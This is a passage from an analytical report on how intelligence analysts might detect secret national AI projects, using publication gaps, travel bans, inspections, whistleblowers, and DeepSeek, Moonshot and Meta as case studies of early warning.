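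Holloway's figures show that a headcount would have done little to distinguish the German bomb project from the Soviet one. He has seen an estimate of about 1,000 people for the German project, and calculates that the Soviet one was of similar size or smaller in early 1945. Only the Soviet project produced a bomb, which it tested in August 1949. The difference was Stalin's decision, two weeks after Hiroshima, to give the bomb priority over everything else. By 1951 the Soviet effort involved more than 600,000 people, but only about 100,000 of them worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made bomb materials. Most of the rest were miners, prospectors and construction workers, whom a count of physicists would have missed.

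Physical evidence also failed to give the United States much warning. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that American estimates in the late 1940s of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied widely because so little information came out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. That figure was misleading, because once Stalin wanted uranium badly enough, Soviet prospectors found large deposits in East Germany and Central Asia. Estimates of China's future computing power based on the chips that America refuses to sell it could mislead in the same way, although advanced chip factories are much harder to build than mines.

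Long-range monitoring by the US Naval Research Laboratory detected the 1949 Soviet nuclear test. The Soviet government kept quiet about the test until President Truman announced it three weeks later. Radioactive debris is about as pure an index as exists, but it appears only after the weapon works.

### Counting authors who vanish

A modern analyst could try to turn Flyorov's observation into a statistical test. Suppose a country has 5,000 leading AI authors and 15% of them normally stop publishing each year because they retire, become managers or lose interest, so the analyst expects 750 to stop. Then a secret project recruits 200 of the 5,000, who all stop publishing. About 30 of them would have stopped anyway, so the project adds 170, for a total of 920.

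If each author's decision is independent and the 15% never changes, the ordinary year-to-year variation in the count has a standard deviation of

√(5,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 25.

The extra 170 are 6.7 standard deviations above the expected number, far too many to attribute to chance. On these assumptions, a government could not remove even 200 people from a field of 5,000 without being detected.

The assumptions are the trouble. Suppose the normal rate itself varies from year to year with a standard deviation of three percentage points, so that 12% or 18% would be unremarkable. Three points of 5,000 is 150 people, and the combined standard deviation becomes

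√(25² + 150²) ≈ 152.

The same 170 missing authors are now only 1.1 standard deviations above normal. If one hypothesis predicts 750 and the other 920, and the analyst counts 920, the likelihood ratio is roughly

exp(d² ÷ 2),

where d is the gap in standard deviations. With a perfectly stable rate, the ratio runs into the billions. With the unstable rate it is about 1.9, which would raise a 10% suspicion of a secret project to about 17%. For the gap to reach even three standard deviations, the normal rate could vary by no more than about one percentage point. AI publishing is nowhere near that steady, given how fast NeurIPS has been growing.

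Commercial secrecy alone could obscure the result. If a company that employs 400 of the authors tells them to stop publishing, about 340 more people than usual will stop, twice as many as the secret project added. American laboratories have been growing more restrictive about publishing. Authors also stop publishing in groups, when a start-up hires a whole team or a company moves its researchers to product work. Because these decisions are not independent, the figure of 25 was too small.

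Flyorov had an easier problem. Researchers at many universities had stopped publishing on a whole subject at the same time, soon after the most exciting discovery in the field, and none of those universities had a product to protect. An analyst of AI would do better to look for a similar pattern than to compare totals. If 170 unrelated researchers stopped publishing, that would be less suspicious than if thirty specialists in one narrow subject did, when the thirty used to write together, still have the same addresses and have no new employer, product or start-up to explain it.

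It takes time to detect that a researcher has stopped publishing. An author who misses one annual conference may have had a paper rejected, so the analyst needs at least two missed conferences before reading much into the absence. A database can also hide a disappearance if it merges two people called Wang Wei, because the other's papers will make the missing one appear to be still publishing.

A careful state could defeat the test by letting its secret researchers publish minor results under their own names. It could also staff the project with new graduates, who were never among the 5,000. Chinese officials may well know the Flyorov precedent. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has told the story under a headline about how halted journals revealed the American bomb project.

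### Limits on travel

China has been restricting foreign travel by its AI specialists, and outsiders have tried to infer from this what those specialists know. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travelers might reveal secrets or that the US might detain them as a bargaining chip. The restrictions have since grown much tighter.

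| Date | Reported measure |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice to leading AI figures to avoid the United States |
| August 2025 | Tighter travel limits on public employees in general |
| From early 2026 | Limits on top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| September 15, 2026 | National rules allowing exit bans to protect "industrial or technological security" |
| Late September 2026 | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need permission |

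The August 2025 item, from Wong's (2025) *China Limits Public Employees' Travel, Clamps Down on Students Abroad*, is in the table to show the background level of control, though it isn't specific to AI. If Beijing was already limiting travel by government workers, limits on AI staff are less surprising and therefore less informative. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), a Slovenian report on the family rule, also notes that similar restrictions have existed in China for years.

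China's cabinet, the State Council, released the national travel rules in July 2026, and they took effect in September. According to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, citizens who break technology import and export rules can be barred from leaving the country. People who engage in illegal activities abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the authorities could define the offenses vaguely and adjust them easily. In a report carried by the Thai site RYT9, the Japanese news agency Kyodo said that the rules target technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, and that it was unclear how officials would enforce them.

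Bloomberg reported on September 28, citing unnamed sources, that the travel rule had been extended to families. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the rule covers certain executives whose work Beijing considers critical to state security, and their close relatives need approval even for short trips. The government reportedly plans to lengthen the list.

These limits keep researchers away from foreign conferences and customers, and they may put off people who are thinking of coming home. A government would hardly accept those drawbacks for staff it thought unimportant, so the limits are better evidence than a speech of how much Beijing values these people. But they don't measure how good these people's unreleased work is. A country with a secret breakthrough would want to keep its experts at home, and so would a country that was behind and had few experts to lose. The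 limits are therefore weak evidence of a breakthrough, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

Fear of poaching explains the details of the travel limits better than fear of leaks does. Bloomberg links officials' worries to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, a deal that Beijing later ordered Meta to undo. The rule on families also fits fear of poaching, because an engineer whose family has to stay behind has a strong reason to return, whereas keeping children from going on holiday would do little to prevent an indiscreet remark at a conference. So the limits mainly indicate that officials fear losing engineers.

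Travel bans would reveal more if outsiders learned of one on someone unexpected. Everyone already knew that DeepSeek's senior engineers mattered. A ban on several obscure staff at an institute with no known AI work would be a good reason to look at that institute. However, the government does not publish the list of people banned, so analysts depend on leaks, which tend to be about famous companies.

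The restrictions also make other talent data harder to interpret. If people cannot leave, China's retention rate may rise further without Chinese laboratories becoming more attractive. Bloomberg expects that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Fewer senior people and more recent graduates would then leave, and specialists abroad might hesitate to return because they could not be sure of getting out again. Talent flows before and after 2026 therefore reflect choices made under different rules.

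### Insiders beside inspectors

Baker and colleagues, who study how to enforce future AI treaties, compare ways to detect cheating by states. Some methods rely on devices in data centers and others on staff. The devices could eventually have the smallest margins of error, but a cheating state could probably get around them until engineers solve their remaining technical problems. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology and could begin with little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

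| Method | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Large sites, including undeclared ones | What the chips are doing, and small or well-disguised sites |
| Inspection of a data center | Its size, its equipment and whether it follows agreed rules | A site that nobody has told the inspectors about |
| Interviews with staff | Purpose, methods and contradictions between accounts | Whatever the staff do not know or can lie about convincingly |
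| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and the intentions behind them | Programs small, loyal or frightened enough for nobody to come forward |
| Spying | Any of these, without the other state's consent | Anything out of the spies' reach, and other countries may not trust the findings |

For intelligence analysts, the most important difference between inspectors and whistleblowers is that only inspectors need the other government's permission. A whistleblower just needs a way to get in touch, so Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowers with satellites, as a method that a country can use on its own. They note that a state could respond by cutting staff off, physically or electronically, from anyone they might tell. To counter this, they suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, but those meetings would again require the government's permission.

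A smaller secret project is less likely to be exposed by its own staff. Suppose each person in the project has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one does so within the year is about 63%. With 200, it is 18%, and it takes five years to reach 63%. Real chances are not independent, because a state chooses its most loyal people and one arrest frightens everyone else. The arithmetic still explains why Wasil and colleagues list a smaller organization as a way to evade whistleblowers. A small organization is also harder to detect by counting authors, so the two methods based on people tend to fail together. Power use is a more independent check, since it depends on the chips rather than the staff.

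Rewards can bring insiders forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. The legal system protected them, but an engineer who exposed a Chinese military project would risk prison, and the travel rules make it harder to leave the country first. Staff at American laboratories can speak more freely, so insiders are probably a better source for Beijing than for Washington.

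Insiders can also be sincerely wrong about their own program when each knows only part of it. Kurchatov could not say which of his ideas came from spies, and many Soviet bomb physicists believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. One of them, answering honestly in 1947, would have given a false account of how the Soviet Union was making progress. Khariton directed the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos from 1946, and Holloway does not think outsiders knew this until the 1980s.

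A hostile government can also plant a false insider, and one persuasive engineer with an invented story would cost much less than a sham data center. Soviet physicists took this danger seriously enough that when Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, Khariton's team checked all of it themselves. AI analysts can't test every claim about an unreleased model this way. But if an engineer names the building where the work is happening, analysts can check images of it for the power and cooling that the story requires.

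## Which gave earlier warning: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta

Three recent cases allow a rough test of whether talent data or compute data give earlier warning. Two Chinese start-ups, DeepSeek in January 2025 and Moonshot in July 2026, released models that surprised most observers. Meta went on a famous hiring spree in 2025 and had plenty of chips, but the model it released in October 2026 was well behind the leaders.

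A chip purchase that stays secret gives no warning, however early it happens. Hindsight is the main danger in this test. Anyone who knows that a company succeeded can find early signs of that success, and may not notice that many failed companies showed the same signs. Sources from before each release are therefore better evidence than later ones.

### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. 于 (2023) interviewed High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in *The Madness of High-Flyer* for the Chinese business outlet Waves. High-Flyer had about 100 graphics cards in 2015 and 1,100 in 2019. In 2021 it invested in the supercomputer Firefly II, which cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) and had roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

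The purchase came more than three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough, but it was easy to misread in 2021 because hedge funds can use such chips to predict prices. Many people assumed that High-Flyer did, though Liang told the interviewer that trading alone would have needed only a few cards. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that acquaintances saw the chip-buying as a quirky hobby. One of Liang's business partners, who had better access than any foreign analyst, admitted, "We didn't take him seriously." The partner remembered a nerdy man with a terrible haircut who talked about building a 10,000-chip cluster.

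High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large AI models, and the interview appeared on May 23. From then on, anyone who read Chinese could have known what the chips were for. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, so the compute record gave about 20 months' warning.

In August 2024, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) described the cluster's roughly 1,250 machines, each with eight A100s. DeepSeek had built a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's standard server design, with about 83% of the performance for 60% of the price. The paper is evidence of skill as well as computing capacity, because getting that performance from cheaper equipment required engineers who could write their own software for moving data between chips.

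The compute record was much worse at showing how many chips DeepSeek had by the time it trained R1. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only the 10,000 A100s. In late 2024, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* quoted Dylan Patel's best guess that the company had more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which followed the A100. His estimate is more than five times the acknowledged number, and the newer chips are also faster.

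Chip data could also have led analysts to underrate the company. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, DeepSeek needed more than its original stockpile to compete. Liang said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. An analyst relying on that statement might have expected DeepSeek to fall behind, but it found ways to train more efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 model, on which it built R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, which 2,000 chips could supply in about two months. That figure excludes all the experiments before the final training run, so it understates the total chip time the company needed.

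### DeepSeek's recruits

The first useful information about DeepSeek's staff appeared in the same interview as the information about its chips, so neither gave earlier warning than the other. Liang said that hiring had begun in late 2022, after ChatGPT became popular, and that High-Flyer was lending DeepSeek some of its own people. New graduates and people one or two years out of university held most of the core technical jobs.

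Chip holdings were still a more informative sign than hiring. Plenty of Chinese start-ups were hiring bright graduates in 2023, but at most five companies in China had over 10,000 AI chips, according to figures from a Chinese business magazine.

Little record remains of DeepSeek's job advertisements from 2023 and 2024. One candidate on Glassdoor described a four-week interview process in Beijing in January 2024, with a written test on probability, machine learning and programming language models. This confirms that DeepSeek was hiring researchers, but any serious AI company might set such a test. Huanqiu's *实习生月薪过万!DeepSeek梁文锋谈招聘标准* reported 52 open positions in February 2025, at a company of about 150 people. The advertisements were national news by then, but DeepSeek had already released R1.

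Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) reported on March 24 that DeepSeek had posted 17 openings, including several for specialists in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* says the company's new agent team released its first product in August, about five months later. But Chinese companies were in the middle of a craze for agents, so many people would have guessed that DeepSeek would build one, and the postings gave no sign of how good it would be.

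Some job postings are evidence about computing power. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek had advertised a data center operations job in Inner Mongolia. Satellite analysts can use a posting like this to decide where to look for new construction.

### Who saw DeepSeek coming

The clearest early warning came from DeepSeek's published work. On May 13, 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the company's V2 model and its accompanying paper in *Import AI 372* (Clark, 2024). He called it "a really good model" and inferred that the team deeply understood the infrastructure needed to train ambitious models. DeepSeek's engineers had rewritten the low-level code that runs on Nvidia's chips, which few people can do well. They had also invented a way for a model to keep track of earlier text using much less memory.

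Clark wrote this eight months before R1. He didn't need a headcount or a list of returnees, because the paper's technical content was direct evidence of what the team could do. Papers can be used to track talent, but an analyst who only counted the names on this one would have missed that evidence.

ChinaTalk's translation of Liang's second interview, from July 2024, mentions that the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. In its introduction, written a few months after the interview, ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". By then, DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1. People who followed the company closely were therefore far less surprised than stock market investors in January 2025, when Nvidia lost about $600 billion in value in a day.

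The US government seems to have been surprised mainly that the model came from China. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said that before the company released its first reasoning model, it told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up in about five months, within that estimate, but OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

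So OpenAI would have learned nothing new from an indicator that predicted the date, but one that drew attention to the right company would have been very useful. The compute record of 2023 nearly did that, and the V2 paper did it in 2024.

### How many companies looked the same

A sign is of little use if most companies that show it fail. High-Flyer was one of five Chinese companies with 10,000 chips, and the others were well-known technology companies such as Baidu. An analyst who expected a breakthrough from one of the five would have had four other candidates, most of them much more famous than High-Flyer.

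Suppose that 50 Chinese companies were trying to build large models in May 2023, and that exactly one of them would get close to the frontier within two years. A company chosen at random would have a 2% chance of being that one. If there was a 90% chance that the successful company would be one of the five with 10,000 chips, each of those five would have an 18% chance. If 30 of the 50 were hiring talented graduates, and there was also a 90% chance that the successful company would be one of them, each of those 30 would have only a 3% chance. The 50, the 30 and the 90% are assumptions, but the result depends mainly on how few companies show each sign.

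Liu (2025), in *What is the DeepSeek effect*, reports that High-Flyer was not the only Chinese quantitative fund building AI models. Treating a hedge fund's chip purchases and hiring of AI researchers as a warning sign would therefore have produced some false alarms.

DeepSeek may also be a poor guide to Chinese AI in general. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the investor Kevin Xu called the company idiosyncratic and more like a university laboratory than a normal Chinese technology company. Its success shows that China could produce one such laboratory, but not how many more there are.

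### The Hoover study of DeepSeek's authors

The best-known study of DeepSeek's staff, by Zegart and Johnston, came out after R1's release. They looked up the 223 authors credited on the company's five main papers in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research papers, which had affiliations for 201 of them. Of those, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions, while 49 had been at an American institution at some point. The latest affiliation was Chinese for 171 and American for 15.

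The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Main papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors of every main paper | 31 | 31 |
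| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The Hoover Institution says that most of its earlier findings have become stronger. One exception is the finding that most of DeepSeek's researchers are home-grown, because the share with only Chinese affiliations fell slightly and the share with American affiliations rose.

The update also lacks affiliations for about one author in four, compared with about one in ten in the first study. The home-grown share of the whole group would be 65% if all 85 authors without affiliations had worked only in China, and 41% if none had. The true share is probably nearer 65%, because Zegart and Johnston found that authors without affiliations in their first study had published very little and were probably junior.

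An analyst could have done much of this work in May 2024, before R1, when the V2 paper listed 156 contributors, but it probably would not have given useful warning. Nearly all conference authors who work in China took their first degree there, so one would expect a Chinese laboratory to have mostly home-grown staff whether or not it is about to succeed. To show that DeepSeek's staff were unusual, the researchers would have needed to run the same search on several other Chinese laboratories, including ones that failed.

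Zegart and Johnston compared citation counts for DeepSeek and OpenAI researchers. The 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1 model had a median of 338 citations, compared with 249 for DeepSeek's authors and 501 for the 31 people on all five DeepSeek papers. Zegart and Johnston take this as evidence that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were more established than their American rivals. But the comparison is unequal because it matches DeepSeek's most consistent contributors with everyone credited on o1.

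Citations counted after a success are also a bad early indicator. The Hoover Institution attributes part of the rise in citations from 249 to 681 to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work, so DeepSeek's researchers now look more distinguished partly because of R1's success.

### Liang Wenfeng's American career

The Hoover data almost certainly record some careers incorrectly. Zegart and Johnston place Liang among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States several times, but his published biographies describe no such moves. Kurtenbach (2025), in *Upstart Chinese AI company DeepSeek's founder started out as a low-key hedge*, reports that Liang was born in Guangdong and studied in Zhejiang, both in China. According to 于, he then lived in a cheap rented house in Chengdu while looking for a way to use AI in business. The July 2024 interview,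 which predates the study, contrasts his local background with the overseas experience of other fund founders.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex combined Liang with somebody else of the same name. Deciding which papers belong to which person is particularly hard when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. For example, 梁文锋 and 梁文峰 are different names, but both become Wenfeng Liang. OpenAlex acknowledges that its software may split one person's papers among several profiles or merge several people's papers into a single profile.

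Other records in the study look just as doubtful:

- Besides Boston Children's Hospital, the current American affiliations of DeepSeek authors include a Florida health company and the drug company Otsuka.
- Past affiliations include ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which publishes copyright licenses. Software may have mistaken the small print of a paper for an employer.
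- Panpan Huang appears as one of four authors who never studied or worked in China. Yet An and colleagues list Huang on a paper whose only address is DeepSeek's in Beijing.
- Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang contributed to all five DeepSeek papers, but the study puts them in the group that went to America and stayed.
- One author with long ties to the University of Southern California appears only as "B. Zhang", an initial and one of China's commonest surnames.

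The overall figures also suggest that some profiles merge different people's records. The 211 authors with OpenAlex profiles were linked to 499 institutions in total and averaged 61 publications each. Liang had described the people behind V2 as mostly new graduates, doctoral students and others a few years out of university, who would rarely have 61 publications. Zegart and Johnston noticed that a small group had far longer records than the rest and concluded that DeepSeek's team was more experienced than people thought. Some members surely are experienced, but merged profiles would produce the same pattern.

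A few months before the study, *recent bugs in name disambiguation* (Priem, 2024) warned OpenAlex users about new errors. The catalog had begun using ORCID records to match authors with papers. An ORCID record lists a person's papers but doesn't identify which author of each paper that person is, so the software could attach the record to a coauthor. Priem expected a fix in January 2025, the month before Zegart and Johnston collected their data. Merged profiles were still a problem in May 2026, when *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) reported an author whose profile apparently included a biomedical researcher's work.

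Affiliation data can also be wrong because an algorithm mistakes one institution for another. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes an algorithm that linked a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese organization on a US trade blacklist because a department at one had a name similar to the other's. Some of DeepSeek's supposed links to American hospitals could have arisen the same way, even if every researcher was correctly identified.

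Zegart and Johnston mention few limitations. Their notes explain that 11 authors had no OpenAlex profile, that another 10 had no affiliation data, and that two versions of the R1 paper listed slightly different authors. They also caution that affiliations alone do not reveal a person's intentions. They do not discuss authors who share a name. In its shorter version of the study, Stanford HAI reports that 89% of the researchers have had a Chinese affiliation, whereas the full paper gives 98%. The true figure should be close to 100%, because they all wrote papers for a Chinese company.

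### What merged namesakes do to mobility figures

*Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition* (2024) warns that errors in matching authors can bias findings about careers. These errors are especially harmful in studies of movement. Suppose one Wei Wang has always worked in Hangzhou and another in Boston. If a database merges them and they publish in alternate years, it will show one researcher moving between China and the United States every year, apparently with close ties to both countries.

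A single misattributed paper can also make it look as if an author spent a short time in the United States. Of the 49 DeepSeek authors with American affiliations, 31 seemed to have spent only one year there. Some probably did, as exchange students or interns, but if half of those 31 stays were errors, the number of authors with American experience would fall from 49 to about 33, or from 24% to 17%.

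The same errors make the home-grown share look too small. If a fraction q of the authors who never left China have picked up a namesake's foreign affiliation, then

observed home-grown share = true share × (1 − q).

If the observed share is 55%, the true share would be 61% with q at 10% and 69% with q at 20%. Splitting has the opposite effect, because a researcher's American papers may end up in a separate profile that nobody links to DeepSeek. But the visible mistakes in the study are mostly mergers or wrong institutions, so its finding that more than half of the authors never left China may well understate the share. Its claims about researchers who trained in America and took their knowledge home are much less reliable.

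The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China. However, Zegart and Johnston name four people who were core contributors to both R1 and an earlier DeepSeek model, and their data list a foreign affiliation for each. These affiliations include Carnegie Mellon, the University of Michigan and the British arm of Pharmaron, a drug research company. The findings could both be true, since people can visit a university without taking a degree there, but a drug research company is an odd employer for a language model researcher.

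The 49 authors with American affiliations are few enough that someone could look them up by hand in a few days, using university pages, theses and the researchers' own sites, instead of relying on an automatic match. That would also help intelligence analysts, for whom it could matter a great deal whether a researcher spent ten years in America or has never been there.

### Moonshot

Talent data gave better warning about Moonshot, because its founder, Yang Zhilin, had an impressive public record. A July 2026 profile by the Israeli news site ynet says he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, after four years. Apple, Google and Meta courted him, and Stanford and MIT were interested in him as a postdoctoral researcher, but he went back to China. People close to him said he had always wanted to start an AI company there and would have regretted it all his life if he hadn't.

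Sources disagree about when he returned. Ynet's account suggests that he went home after his doctorate, in 2019 or soon after, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang put his return in 2023. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, about seven years after the earlier date and three after the later one. An analyst whose database recorded the later date would have had about four years less warning.

When Yang founded Moonshot in 2023 to build large models, it was a much stronger sign than his return to China that the country might gain a new competitor, and it came about three years before K3. He could have returned without adding much to China's AI program. Apple, for instance, offered him a senior job at its Beijing office, where he would have counted as a returnee while working for an American company.

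A list of returnees would have included Yang but few of his colleagues. According to ynet, many of the researchers he recruited had studied with him at Tsinghua. Tracking which of his Tsinghua classmates joined Moonshot in 2023 might have shown how strong the team was becoming.

The public compute record was far less helpful. Moonshot had no equivalent of High-Flyer's well-publicized supercomputer, and the news that it depended on chips in other countries came four months after K3. Its job postings showed that it wanted more data center capacity but not how much it already had.

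An analyst could have used this evidence to put Moonshot on a watch list in 2023, but not to predict that it would have a near-frontier model in July 2026. When Waves interviewed Liang in July 2024, it counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Liang thought that two or three of DeepSeek's six rivals might survive. By that estimate, even if every survivor had reached the frontier, each rival's average chance of doing so would have been between 33% and 50%. Yang's record was a reason to rate Moonshot above average, but other start-ups also had accomplished founders.

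### Meta

Meta had the most visible talent indicator of the three companies. In June 2025, it announced the researchers for its new superintelligence laboratory, many of whom it had recruited from rivals. It was also one of Nvidia's largest customers and had far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Someone who trusted either indicator would have expected Meta to move to the front. Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, 2026, about fifteen months after the hiring drive. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That score is for the smaller version, and the Full version may be better, but a gap of 21 points is large.

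So far, talent data and compute data have both given a false alarm about Meta, so combining them would not have prevented the error.

Fifteen months may be too short a time to judge Meta's hiring drive. DeepSeek took about two years from its first hiring to R1, and Moonshot took about three from its founding to K3. Meta started with a large staff and plenty of money, which should have made it faster, but new researchers still have to learn to work together. If its next model reaches the frontier in 2027, the hiring drive will look like an early warning after all.

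The other reason is that nobody knows how good Muse Wonder would have been without the new recruits, who may have kept Meta from falling further behind. A hiring drive, like a large budget for a return program, can also be a response to weakness. If so, the size of Meta's pay offers partly reflected how much trouble the company thought it was in.

Meta's recruits were easy to count because they were already famous, while DeepSeek's were mostly unknown. A talent indicator based on citations or former employers would probably have ranked Meta first, Moonshot second and DeepSeek last, but both Chinese companies did better than Meta relative to expectations. That could be chance, or it could reflect a real weakness of such indicators, if well-known researchers are easier to identify than effective teams.

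### What the comparison can establish

| Company | First useful public talent sign | First useful public compute sign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Account of its hiring, 20 months before R1 | Purpose of its 10,000 chips, 20 months before R1 | R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 |
| Moonshot | Founding by a well-known returnee, about three years before K3 | Reliance on chips abroad, four months after K3 | K3 came close to the frontier in July 2026 |
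| Meta | List of recruits, about 15 months before Muse Wonder | Very large chip purchases, before the hiring drive | Muse Wonder was well behind in late 2026 |

For Moonshot, the talent sign appeared much earlier than the chip sign, while for DeepSeek the two appeared at about the same time. DeepSeek's chips were the more informative sign because so few companies had that many. These cases support watching both signs, and they suggest that a sign's rarity matters more than how early it appears.

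Three cases are too few to determine which indicator is better. If an indicator is right in one of three cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The cases are also not a random sample. DeepSeek and Moonshot are included because they succeeded, so they can be used to check whether an indicator would have missed a success, but not how often it gives a false alarm. Meta is the only one of the three that attracted attention for its inputs before its results, and it is also the only false alarm, as one would expect if false alarms are common but usually forgotten.

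The evidence from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta is also about companies rather than countries. A national program can be strong even if one laboratory fails, because another may succeed.

A fairer test would start with every company or researcher that showed a given sign on a given date. An analyst could take the companies that had 10,000 chips in May 2023, or the seven start-ups of July 2024, and record what each had achieved two years later. For talent, the analyst could list every well-cited researcher who returned to China in 2023 and started an AI company, then count how many of the companies built a model near the frontier. The lists would have to come from documents of the time, because a list made today would include DeepSeek and Moonshot but probably omit companies that closed.

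## Whether headcount still matters when AI does the research

Researcher counts are useful only if people do the research, and in leading laboratories AI now does part of it. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) judged in May that AI had already automated a major component of AI research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

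A laboratory that runs AI agents on its chips gets research labor from compute. If the agents do good enough work, a laboratory with 100 people and many chips may make faster progress than one with 1,000 people and few chips, in which case headcount would rank the two in the wrong order.

### Labor and experiments

AI research takes labor, to think of ideas and write code, and computing power, to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a standard production function:

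R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

R is research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is labor, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Labor includes people and AI agents, which count as the number of researchers they could replace.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. It is the percentage by which a laboratory that keeps its costs down will raise its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute:

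σ = % change in (K ÷ L) ÷ % change in (wage ÷ price of compute).

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is above 1, the two are substitutes, because researchers can plan more carefully and run fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and good ideas go untested until chips are available. At zero, extra labor is useless without extra chips.

Suppose a large laboratory has 1,000 researchers and no agents, and a small one has 100 researchers and agents that do the work of another 8,900. The small laboratory has nine times the labor but only a quarter of the chips for experiments. With γ at 0.5, the same inputs give opposite rankings:

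| | Large laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Agents, in researcher equivalents | 0 | 8,900 |
| Chips for experiments | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Research effort if σ = 2 | 1 | 3.06 |
| Research effort if σ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.49 |

When σ is 2, the small laboratory's effort is (0.5 × √¼ + 0.5 × √9)², or about three times the large one's. When σ is 0.5, it is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 ÷ 9), or about 0.49 times the large one's. An unlimited number of agents could raise this only to 0.50, because the supply of chips limits the research.

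Headcount is a poor guide to the small laboratory's research effort in either case. Hiring another 100 people would raise that effort by about 1% if σ is 2, and by almost nothing if σ is 0.5. A compute bottleneck, which people often cite as a reason to doubt that AI will transform research, is therefore a reason to count chips rather than researchers.

But this arithmetic treats an agent as a perfect replacement for a researcher, as Whitfill and Wu do in their model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead divides research into complementary tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that better AI shrinks the human share. If people must do a share h of the work and agents do the rest s times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of

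1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

If people must do 20% of the work and AI agents do the rest 10 times as fast, research goes 3.6 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise that only to 5 times, because the human share of the work would still take just as long. The value of a headcount therefore depends mainly on whether AI can replace people, which is a separate question from whether labor can replace experiments.

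### Why the estimates of σ disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared the company's research compute per employee with its wages relative to the price of computing.

The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee.

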